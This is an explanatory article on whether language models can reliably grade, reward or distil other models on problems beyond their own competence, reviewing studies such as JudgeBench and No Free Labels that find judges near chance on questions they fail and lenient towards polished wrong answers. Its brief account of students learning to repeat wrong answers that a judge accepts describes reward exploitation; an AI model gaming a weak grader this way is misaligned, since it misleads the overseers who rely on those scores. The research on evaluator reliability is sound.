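# Can a model judge or teach on problems it cannot solve? Competence boundaries in AI supervision

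## What do pass rate and competence boundary mean when one model supervises another?

Large language models now do much of the work of assessing and training other language models. They grade answers, provide training rewards, comment on drafts and generate examples for smaller models to learn from. Human experts can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, and programs that check answers against a key only help where a key exists. Developers therefore tend to use the strongest model they can get to supervise the others.

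Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of 1,000 mathematics problems, and a developer uses it to grade a weaker model's answers to the whole set, including the 200 problems it got wrong itself. Its grades on those 200 may be useful, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. But they may also be useless, or wrong more often than right, and the 80% pass rate isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

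The supervising model is the *teacher*, and the model it trains or evaluates is the *student*. A teacher acts as a *judge* when it assesses an answer without seeing the correct one. A *checker* is a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs it against tests. Many papers use "verifier" for either one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a judge, and *Verify Before You Distill* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a checker.

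The simplest form of supervision is a verdict on a single answer, either "correct" or "incorrect" or a score on a scale. A preference picks the better of two answers to the same problem. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), warns against inferring preferences from scores, because a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still not prefer the first when comparing them side by side. A written critique explains what is wrong with an answer or suggests how to improve it.

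The remaining form is a token-by-token target. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes a solution, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each point in that text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. OPD uses the student's own text because, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains, a solution the teacher wrote separately no longer shows how to continue once the student has made a wrong step. The teacher never has to produce its own answer, so the procedure doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem.

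Automatic grading relies on verdicts, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that the resulting scores feed into capability assessments and decisions about releasing models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that language models averaged below 40% for substance on the written part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and that another language model's grades for their work diverged substantially from those of human assessors. This is one exam and a few models that are now old, but the case is typical in that the grader belonged to the same class of systems that had just failed the task.

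In reinforcement learning, a student makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Where no checker exists, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward, and the student then learns to repeat the wrong answers the judge accepts. Distillation has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues observe that standard OPD applies the teacher's probabilities to every problem without testing whether the teacher is reliable on it.

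### Pass rates

The *pass rate* is the probability that a model solves a problem in one sampled attempt. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, let $G$ be a model, $x$ a problem with correct answer $y^*(x)$, $r$ a response that $G$ samples for $x$, and $a(r)$ the final answer in that response. Then

$$p_G(x) = \Pr[\,a(r) = y^*(x) \mid r \sim G(\cdot \mid x)\,].$$

The pass rate $p_G(D)$ on a set of problems $D$ is the mean of $p_G(x)$ over the set. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Zhou and colleagues estimate them from 64 responses per problem. A model that gets 48 of the 64 right has an estimated pass rate of 0.75 on that problem.

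Two teachers with very different abilities can both average 80% on a thousand problems. The first solves 800 of them every time and never solves the other 200. The second has a pass rate of 0.8 on every problem. It also gets about 200 wrong on each run, but which ones it gets wrong varies from run to run, so no particular problem is a reason to worry about its supervision.

Real models seem closer to the first kind. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, sampled four attempts from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on each of 4,997 mathematics problems. About 38% of the attempts succeeded. If the model had had the same 38% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 85% of them at least once and only about 2% all four times. It actually solved 56% at least once and 21% all four times. Its successes were concentrated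 on certain problems, so it makes sense to talk about problems that a given model cannot solve, or solves only rarely.

The student's successes and failures cluster too, and not always on the same problems as the teacher's. Some invented numbers:

| Problem | Teacher's pass rate | Student's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.75 |
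| Average | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The teacher's average pass rate is twice the student's. But on problem E the student succeeds in 75% of attempts and the teacher in 10%, so supervision that relies on the teacher's own solution to E will probably push the student toward a wrong answer.

*DuoOPD* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in training. The teacher averaged 79% on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the student averaged 37% before training. Across the student's training responses, both models were right in 56.9% of cases, only the teacher in 21.5%, only the student in 6.9%, and neither in 14.7%.

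The 6.9% figure overstates how often the student could solve a question that the teacher could not. The questions have four options, so a student guessing at random would be right on a quarter of those the teacher missed, and this student was right on about a third (6.9 out of 21.6). Yu and colleagues also recorded only one teacher response per question, so some of the teacher's failures were bad luck.

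Mathematics gives firmer evidence, since a lucky guess is rarely right. Zhang and colleagues drew three attempts from the teacher on each training problem and selected the problems where fewer than two succeeded. On those, a student with 4 billion parameters got at least one of its four attempts right in about 81% of the recorded groups, and a student with 35 billion did so in about 90%. Because this measure requires only one success in four, the students' pass rates may well be below the teacher's on many of these problems, but the students could clearly solve most of them some of the time.

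### The competence boundary

A teacher $T$'s *competence boundary* separates the problems it solves with at least a chosen probability $\tau$ from the rest. Problem $x$ is inside the boundary if $p_T(x) \geq \tau$ and beyond it otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ at two thirds and give the teacher three attempts at each problem, so a problem counts as inside when at least two succeed.

The boundary depends on how it is defined, most visibly on the choice of threshold. In Ma's data, 56% of the problems fall inside Qwen3-32B's boundary if the model must solve a problem at least once in four attempts, and 21% do if it must succeed all four times.

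Measuring a pass rate with only a few attempts makes the competence boundary imprecise. If a model must get at least two of three attempts right to count as solving a problem, it will still pass about one time in ten when its true pass rate is 0.2, and fail about as often when its true pass rate is 0.8. A large number of attempts changes what "solves" means. A model with a pass rate of 0.1 is almost certain to produce at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, but someone then has to work out which one it is.

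The conditions of the test matter as well. They include:

- the wording of the prompt,
- the thinking budget, meaning how much intermediate reasoning the model may write before it answers,
- and any tools allowed, since a model that slips on long multiplications will stop slipping once it can run a calculator.

Ma ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and it would very likely solve more problems without those restrictions. The checker's rules also affect which problems count as solved. Yu and colleagues gave no credit for a correct option if the student left out the required box around it.

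A pass rate is therefore only meaningful together with the settings used to measure it, which should ideally match those in which the teacher supervises. If a teacher solves problems with long reasoning but judges answers without any, it has a different competence boundary in each setting, and the measured one may not apply when it judges.

The competence boundary describes which problems a model can solve, but a teacher might supervise well on problems outside it or badly on problems inside it. For distillation, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, distinguish whether the teacher's own response to a problem succeeds from whether its probabilities are helpful at each point of the student's text. For judging, Zhou and colleagues find that the ability to solve and the ability to judge generally go together, but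 the strength of the link varies with the difficulty of the problem. Experiments have to establish separately how informative the boundary is for each form of supervision.

### Measuring a judge

To measure a judge, we need answers whose correctness is already known. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language model's grades for GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the ratings of people who had the official answers. The table, a *confusion matrix*, shows percentages of all answers.

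| | Correct, according to the raters | Incorrect, according to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Grader rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2 / (61.2 + 10.8) = 0.85. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 0.9 / (0.9 + 27.1) = 0.03. This judge is strict, accepting almost no wrong answers but also rejecting about one correct answer in seven.

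*Youden's index*, or J, combines these rates by subtracting FPR from TPR, which gives 0.82. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, (0.85 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.91. It always equals (J + 1) / 2, so either figure can be calculated from the other.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts 70% of answers regardless of quality has a TPR and an FPR of 0.7, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is right. A judge with a negative J accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Collot and colleagues note that one could repair such a judge by reversing its verdicts, but that requires knowing that J is negative, which nobody knows for problems without an answer key.

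When a judge compares two models and has the same error rates on both, the expected gap it measures is the true accuracy gap multiplied by J. With a J of 0.82, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.2 points on average. When a judge supplies rewards for training, the sign of J matters most. In the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), training improves the student while J is positive and makes it worse once J is negative.

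Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for J because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers as well as on the judge. A judge that accepts everything scores 90% when 90% of the answers are correct, and a judge that rejects everything scores the same when 90% are wrong, but both judges have a J of 0.

The distortion can also reverse the ranking of two working judges. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%), but judge A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). A judge that never flagged anything would have a raw accuracy of 92%, higher than either.

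Problems beyond a teacher's boundary are often hard for the student too, so most of the student's answers to them may be wrong, and a judge can reach high raw accuracy by rejecting every answer. J does not reward this, but it has a different weakness when computed over easy and hard problems together.

Suppose the earlier teacher, which solves 800 of 1,000 problems, grades one student answer to each. On the 800 it solves, 640 of the student's answers are correct, and the teacher accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. On the other 200, 40 answers are correct, and the teacher accepts 30% of correct and wrong answers alike. Overall, its TPR is 0.91, its FPR is 0.18 and its J is about 0.74, which looks respectable. But on the 200 problems it cannot solve, J is exactly 0, and those problems account for 48 of the 56 wrong answers it accepts.

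## Do models grade worse on questions they answer wrongly?

Some real judges resemble the hypothetical teacher in the last example. On questions that a model answers wrongly, its verdicts agree with those of human experts only slightly more often than chance, unless it has a correct answer to compare with. The clearest evidence comes from 2024 models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the measurement with today's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

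### Early tests

Before the effect had been measured, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) suspected in *LiveBench* that a model that struggles with a hard mathematics or reasoning question would also struggle to tell whether a given answer to it is right. This is one reason their benchmark contains only questions that a program can score.

They allowed two exceptions. The first is problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding a school timetable without clashes can take a very long time, but checking a finished one is quick. The second is when the judge already has the correct answer.

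To test the idea, White and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus. The questions came from two American school mathematics competitions (AMC and AIME), a British one (SMC), and Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who has which hobby, food or nationality. The error rates below are theirs. The values of J follow from those rates, together with the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were correct.

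| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate | Error rate on its own answers | J | Error rate on Claude 3 Opus's answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMC | 71% | 35% | 0.27 | 29% | 0.41 |
| AMC | 54% | 38% | 0.22 | 39% | 0.25 |
| Zebra puzzles | 38% | 42% | 0.26 | 46% | 0.10 |
| AIME | 14% | 21% | 0.75 | 10% | 0.89 |

White and colleagues concluded that model judges are not appropriate for hard mathematics and logic. Their strongest evidence comes from the Zebra puzzles, where GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of its own answers when only 38% were right. It would have made fewer errors by rejecting every answer.

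The AIME results suggest the opposite. GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none of these problems, yet it accepted every correct answer and rejected most of the wrong ones. This is weak evidence, because the two models together produced only six correct answers. Still, given this result, the test can't show that a judge gets steadily worse as the problems get harder for it. White and colleagues call the results "not definitive" and note that a more detailed judging prompt might change them.

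The larger problem is that they compared whole competitions without sorting the questions by whether GPT-4 Turbo had solved them. Its grading errors on the AMC could therefore have been on questions it got right, questions it got wrong, or both.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, measured solving and judging on the same problems. They sampled several GPT-4o responses to each of a large number of hard questions and kept the questions on which some responses were right and others wrong. From these they made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got no credit for a pair if it contradicted itself. Tan and colleagues then asked the same models to solve the questions directly. The table shows each model's accuracy on both tasks.

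| Model | Solving, all questions | Judging, all questions | Solving, coding only | Judging, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Over all questions, the four models rank in the same order for solving as for judging, and for three of them the two scores are within about two points of each other. Tan and colleagues describe the abilities as highly correlated. With only four models, this is suggestive at most. Even equal totals wouldn't show that a judge fails on the same questions it cannot solve, because a model could solve one half of the set and judge only the other half correctly.

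One of their side experiments bears more directly on this. They rebuilt the set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, keeping questions that Claude sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while the other four judges lost between one and seven points. The new pairs were thus much harder for the model that answered those questions unreliably, and only somewhat harder for the others. But the responses were also Claude's own, and a model may find its own mistakes especially convincing. GPT-4o, by contrast, did slightly better on pairs from its own responses than on pairs from Claude's.

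### Splitting the questions

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) separated the questions a judge model answers correctly from those it answers wrongly, which these tests do not do. They built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-part conversations. Financial analysts wrote the questions and reference answers from scratch, and each question took about an hour to write and verify. One asks for the 2023 expense on a two-year telephone lease with uneven payments, and the answer is $7,875.

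Krumdick and colleagues also added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark in which a language model grades conversations. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers to these questions. The researchers checked them and found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. In one, GPT-4 lost a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with an area of 3 had an area of 0. The researchers rewrote the faulty answers by hand.

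Six models then answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response against the reference, and a response with any wrong part counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036 responses. The grades also showed which questions each model could answer. Five of the six models then served as judges, because the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, could not reliably produce verdicts in the required format. Each judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and its final verdict was the majority of five tries.

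Krumdick and colleagues measure agreement with the experts by Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judge and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. A κ of 1 means complete agreement. A κ of 0, like a J of 0, means the judge does no better than chance.

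The table shows κ when judges assess one response at a time, with no reference answer or with a human-written one.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Same questions, human reference | Questions it answered wrongly, no reference | Same questions, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
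| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.18 on the questions it had answered wrongly. The margins of error are wide, at ±0.14 for GPT-4o, which got only about 60 of the 200 questions wrong. But all five judges did worse on the questions they got wrong than on the ones they got right.

Human reference answers largely rule out the possibility that the judges did worse only because these questions are harder for anyone to grade. When given a correct answer to compare with, the same judges scored between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same responses. They could follow the arguments well enough but had lacked the correct answer.

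Comparing κ with and without a reference on the same questions is safer than comparing it between questions a judge can and can't answer, because κ also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. With references, GPT-4o scores 0.81 on questions it failed and 0.59 on questions it answered correctly, which surely doesn't mean that it grades better on the ones it failed. The safer comparison shows the gap, if anything, more clearly. Removing the reference lowers the judges' κ by 0.12 to 0.23 on questions they can answer and by 0.47 to 0.65 on questions they can't. Even Yi 1.5 34B, whose κ without a reference is almost the same for both groups, drops more on the questions it can't answer.

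Choosing the better of two responses is easier, since each of the 604 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect response from different models. But the judges still did worse on questions they had answered wrongly. Without a reference, GPT-4o's κ was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the rest, and Phi-4's fell from 0.67 to −0.08. Phi-4's negative κ may reflect indecision rather than a preference for the wrong response, because Krumdick and colleagues recorded a tie whenever a judge's choice changed with the order of the responses, and a tie can never match the experts' choice.

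Two features of the design affect the size of the gap, in opposite directions. The researchers sorted the questions by a single response from each model, which is a noisy measure of its pass rate. This puts some questions in the wrong group and probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Every judge also graded its own responses, which are wrong by definition on the questions it failed. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accept their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses. Some of the weakness on failed questions therefore comes from judges' bias towards their own work, though at most about one in six of the responses a judge grades can be its own.

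### Supplying the answer

Because the reference matters so much, Krumdick and colleagues also tested what kind of reference works. They compared five options on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and averaged the results across the judges.

| Reference given to the judge | κ |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken at random from another question | 0.50 |
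| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A reference's correctness matters much more than who wrote it. An irrelevant reference does no overall harm, but a plausible wrong one does a lot, mostly by making judges reject correct responses. This may be partly because the judges' prompt stated that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o occasionally overruled the reference anyway. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct response. Krumdick and colleagues saw none of the other judges do this.

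A good reference can also make up for a weak judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, reached a κ of 0.63 over all responses when it had human references. GPT-4o, which answered 68% correctly, reached 0.47 without any. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget would do better to have reference answers checked before paying for a larger judge. The same reference can be used to grade every response to a question, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people only need to verify model-written references, which is less work than writing them.

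Some popular judging prompts tell the judge to answer the question first and then use its own unverified answer as the reference. This can help on average: on JudgeBench, such a prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 57%. But Krumdick and colleagues found that when GPT-4o compared pairs using its own answer as the reference, its κ rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly. None of the five judges gained from its own reference on pairs from questions it had answered wrongly.

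*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation for the whole pattern. A judge with no reference can rely only on its own ability to solve the question, so it grades by solving the question again, whether or not the prompt asks it to. The paper restricts this claim to questions with a single answer and no rubric or outside evidence. A judge can reject an answer without knowing the right one if the units don't match or one step of a proof plainly fails. Such checks may explain why all four models judged the mathematics questions in JudgeBench better than they solved them, Gemini 1.5 Pro by 27 percentage points.

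### Solving the question is not enough

The coding questions in JudgeBench show the reverse. All four models solved far more of them than they judged correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% but judged only 64% correctly. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since it required judges to make the same choice with the answers in either order, but the same rule applied in mathematics, where models did better at judging than at solving. A model can write a working program using any approach that works, but to grade someone else's program it has to follow an approach it might never have chosen and notice the one case in which it fails.

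A wrong answer can also mislead a judge that can solve the problem itself. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023, found that GPT-4 could misgrade answers to math questions that it solved when asked directly. In the data from Krumdick and colleagues, a reference answer modestly improves every judge's grading even on questions the judge had answered correctly. A low pass rate on a question can therefore flag a judge's verdict as suspect, but a high pass rate doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right.

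### Why an overall score can hide the problem

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people over a whole test set. That figure, like the overall J in the earlier example, can look good even when the judge's verdicts on the hardest questions are worthless, and correcting for chance agreement doesn't prevent this. In a hypothetical case, a judge grades 200 responses, 160 to questions it can answer and 40 to questions it can't.

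| | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 133 of 140 | 10 of 20 | 89% | 0.48 |
| Questions it can't answer | 1 of 4 | 9 of 36 | 70% | 0.00 |
| All questions | 134 of 144 | 19 of 56 | 86% | 0.62 |

The judge's agreement is 86%, but nine of the ten responses it accepts on questions it can't answer are wrong.

The overall κ of 0.62 is higher than the κ in either group because the judge accepts most responses to easy questions and few responses to hard ones. Easy questions have more correct responses, so this habit adds to agreement beyond chance over the whole set, but not within either group. Part of the overall score therefore comes from the judge telling easy questions from hard ones, but the developer wanted to know whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

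The same thing happened in the real data. Without references, GPT-4o's κ was 0.47 over all responses and 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly, so its 0.16 on the remaining questions did not lower the overall figure. Yi 1.5 34B's overall κ was 0.38, well above its 0.23 and 0.18 on the two groups.

Newer judges also have weaknesses that don't show in their average scores, although studies of them divide the test set differently. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GLM-5.3 was 96.7% accurate overall at judging whether answers were accurate, but only 62% accurate on the items that the benchmark classes as ambiguous, which produced 106 of its 121 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.5% overall and 70% on the ambiguous items. These figures don't measure the gap found by Krumdick and colleagues, because an ambiguous item isn't necessarily one the judge can't solve.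 *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) breaks down the accuracy of seven judges by eight conditions and also finds that some with high overall scores have narrow weaknesses.

### What is known about current models

Reasoning models are much better judges on average. On JudgeBench, with the same prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 81% at its highest reasoning setting against GPT-4o's 57%, and it improved steadily as it was allowed to reason for longer. These averages show little about how well a model judges the questions it still fails. A model that solves more questions will have a higher average as a judge even if it remains useless on the ones it can't solve. As those questions become fewer and harder, an overall score is even less likely to reveal poor judging on them.

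The closest thing to a current test is small. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two judges try a handful of tasks three times each and scored their solutions with hidden checks. The more expensive judge, a frontier model, solved a task about time intervals only once in three attempts. Its own solutions contained variants of a mistake about touching intervals, and when it judged a submission with the same mistake, it praised the bug. The smaller, cheaper judge solved the task every time and was not fooled by the bug.

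Unlike the larger study, this comparison holds the task fixed and varies the judge, so difficulty alone can't explain why the stronger model did worse. The paper concludes that reliability depends on the combination of judge and task, and that paying for a better model may only get a more articulate version of the same error. It also tested a defence in which the judge commits to its own answer before grading. This helped on the interval task but backfired on a task about durations, which neither judge solved in any attempt. With so few tasks and three attempts at each, the result is a good illustration but not strong evidence.

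The size of the gap for the strongest models of 2026 is therefore unknown. Krumdick and colleagues kept their original models when they revised the paper in April 2026, because each added model would have required experts to grade a new set of responses.

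## Does a better problem solver make a better judge?

Better problem solvers are better judges on average, but their advantage fades on the hardest problems and on answers written by strong solvers. In the broadest test, Zhou and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problem, the model that wrote the answer and the model that judged it.

GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as both solver and judge. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions with about ten options each, and 901 language-reasoning questions, most of them about what follows from a short passage.

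Every model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, which gave its pass rate there. The difficulty of a problem is the average of the 15 pass rates, so a high figure means an easy problem:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{G} p_G(x)$$

Each judge then assessed eight of the 64 solutions from each model, four correct and four wrong where there were enough of both. It received the problem and the solution but no answer key, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

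### On harder problems, judges reject more correct answers

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. As the problems got harder, judges accepted a steadily smaller share of correct answers (TPR), in all three subject areas and for every model family. The share of wrong answers they rejected (1 − FPR) showed no consistent trend.

The judges' written reasoning suggests why. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. What is the probability that the bags end up with the same contents? After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same colour, and he must return either one of those two, so the probability is 1/3. The 15 models averaged a 7.5% pass rate on this problem, but Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest, got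 it right. GPT-4o, as judge, agreed that two of Bob's six balls would work. It then decided that only one particular ball would work, which would give 1/6, but it arrived at 1/5 and marked the correct answer wrong.

To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level. It checked whether GPT-4o had worked out its own full or partial solution and made a mistake in it. On the hard set, GPT-4o had done so in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections. This share grew with difficulty, as one would expect if judges grade by solving the problem and comparing.

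That leaves about 61% of the rejections without a detected solving mistake. Some of these may not be errors. A solution counts as correct in this experiment if its final answer matches the key, but judges were prompted to identify any mistakes. A judge that rejects a solution because it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is roughly following the prompt, and such solutions are probably common on hard multiple-choice questions. The analysis also covers only GPT-4o, so the figure may differ for other judges.

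### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

The solver's strength affected judgments of wrong solutions much more than judgments of correct ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Because the TPR can't exceed 1, this judge's J on Qwen3-32B's solutions was at most 0.17. In all three subject areas, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. Their acceptance rates for correct solutions were mostly above 70% and rose only a little with the solver's strength.

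Strong solvers fail mainly on hard problems, which could have distorted this comparison. To prevent that, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every solver had gotten wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer from each solver for each problem.

They attribute the decline to the kind of mistake being judged. In another example, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 chances in 36) or both pick 2 (1 in 36), so the answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then also counted the odd sums and concluded that the probability was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, spotted the contradiction and calculated 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, but its reasoning was otherwise orderly, and it answered 25/36. The same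 judge accepted that answer and called the reasoning "logically sound and mathematically accurate".

This judge could clearly solve the problem, but when given a well-organised solution, it followed the argument and never made the comparison. Zhou and colleagues checked for the pattern in 98,782 wrong solutions, again using GPT-4.1-mini to read them. Surface errors, which include self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers, became rarer as solvers became stronger.

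Filtering therefore helps weak solvers more than strong ones. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B had a pass rate 10.3 points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o discarded the solutions it judged wrong from both models, the gap was 2.5 points.

Wrong programs from strong solvers are also more likely to pass ordinary software tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on a set of programming problems, using a basic test suite and a more thorough one that determined which programs were wrong. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

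For judges that give scores, though, Iyengar found that the effect could depend on where the passing score is set. He tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on answers from two solvers. With the same passing score for both solvers, the larger solver's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller one's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When he set the passing score separately for each solver, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only nine. The reward models generally gave the larger solver higher scores, for right and wrong answers alike, but could tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as they could for the smaller solver.

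Part of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured may likewise come from judges being more lenient with polished work. Their data can't settle this, because a judge that only outputs "correct" or "incorrect" has no passing score to adjust. Adjusting a passing score also requires answers from the same solver that are already known to be right or wrong. The student becomes a stronger solver during training, so a judge that developers validated on the student's early answers may be considerably worse on the later ones.

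### Where better solving stops helping

Averaged over all problems, the balanced accuracy of the 15 judges rose almost in a straight line with their own pass rates, though less neatly in language reasoning. This agrees with earlier studies such as JudgeBench. The picture changes once the problems are split by difficulty. These are approximate figures for some of the judges in mathematics:

| Average pass rate on the problems | Judge | Judge's own pass rate | Balanced accuracy as a judge |
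|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 (hard) | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | A weaker solver | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 (medium) | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.75 |

On problems of medium difficulty, solving and judging ability have a correlation above 0.9, but the practical effect is rather small. A pass rate 30 points higher came with about five points more balanced accuracy. On hard problems, that gain disappears. Over the wider range of problems with average pass rates between 0.1 and 0.3, balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off near 0.65, a J of 0.3.

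Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges need a minimum level of skill on a type of problem to judge it reliably, and that none of these models had it on the hard ones. That is plausible, but the experiment included no judge good enough at these problems to test it.

The pass rate is also uninformative on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. When every judge can solve a problem, their accuracy depends on whether they notice subtle errors in someone else's work, as in the example with the primes. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks.

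In language reasoning, judges did worse than chance on the hard problems. Zhou and colleagues trace this to questions with only three possible answers. A judge that always gets such a question wrong, and accepts only answers that match its own, rejects every correct answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. The TPR is 0 and the FPR is 0.5, which makes J −0.5 and balanced accuracy 0.25. Real judges aren't this bad, but a few such questions can pull average balanced accuracy below 0.5.

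One of these questions gives a passage that says, among other things, that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The answer key lists "uncertain", presumably because nothing in the passage rules out a mammal being a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer. Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, found its reasoning mostly correct but rejected the answer in favor of "no". Many people would agree with the judge, so some of the measured errors on these questions may come from the benchmark's strict rules.

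Zhou and colleagues compared how well GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filter other models' mathematics solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the hardest and easiest problems, and when the model writing the solutions was strong. In those cases neither judge raised the pass rate by more than about 10 points. A small judge is as good as a large one there mainly because neither helps much.

### Checks with reasoning models and a larger model

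Most of these judges wrote only a short explanation before their verdict. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with two judges that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Both still accepted more correct answers on easier problems and were still worse at catching errors made by strong solvers.

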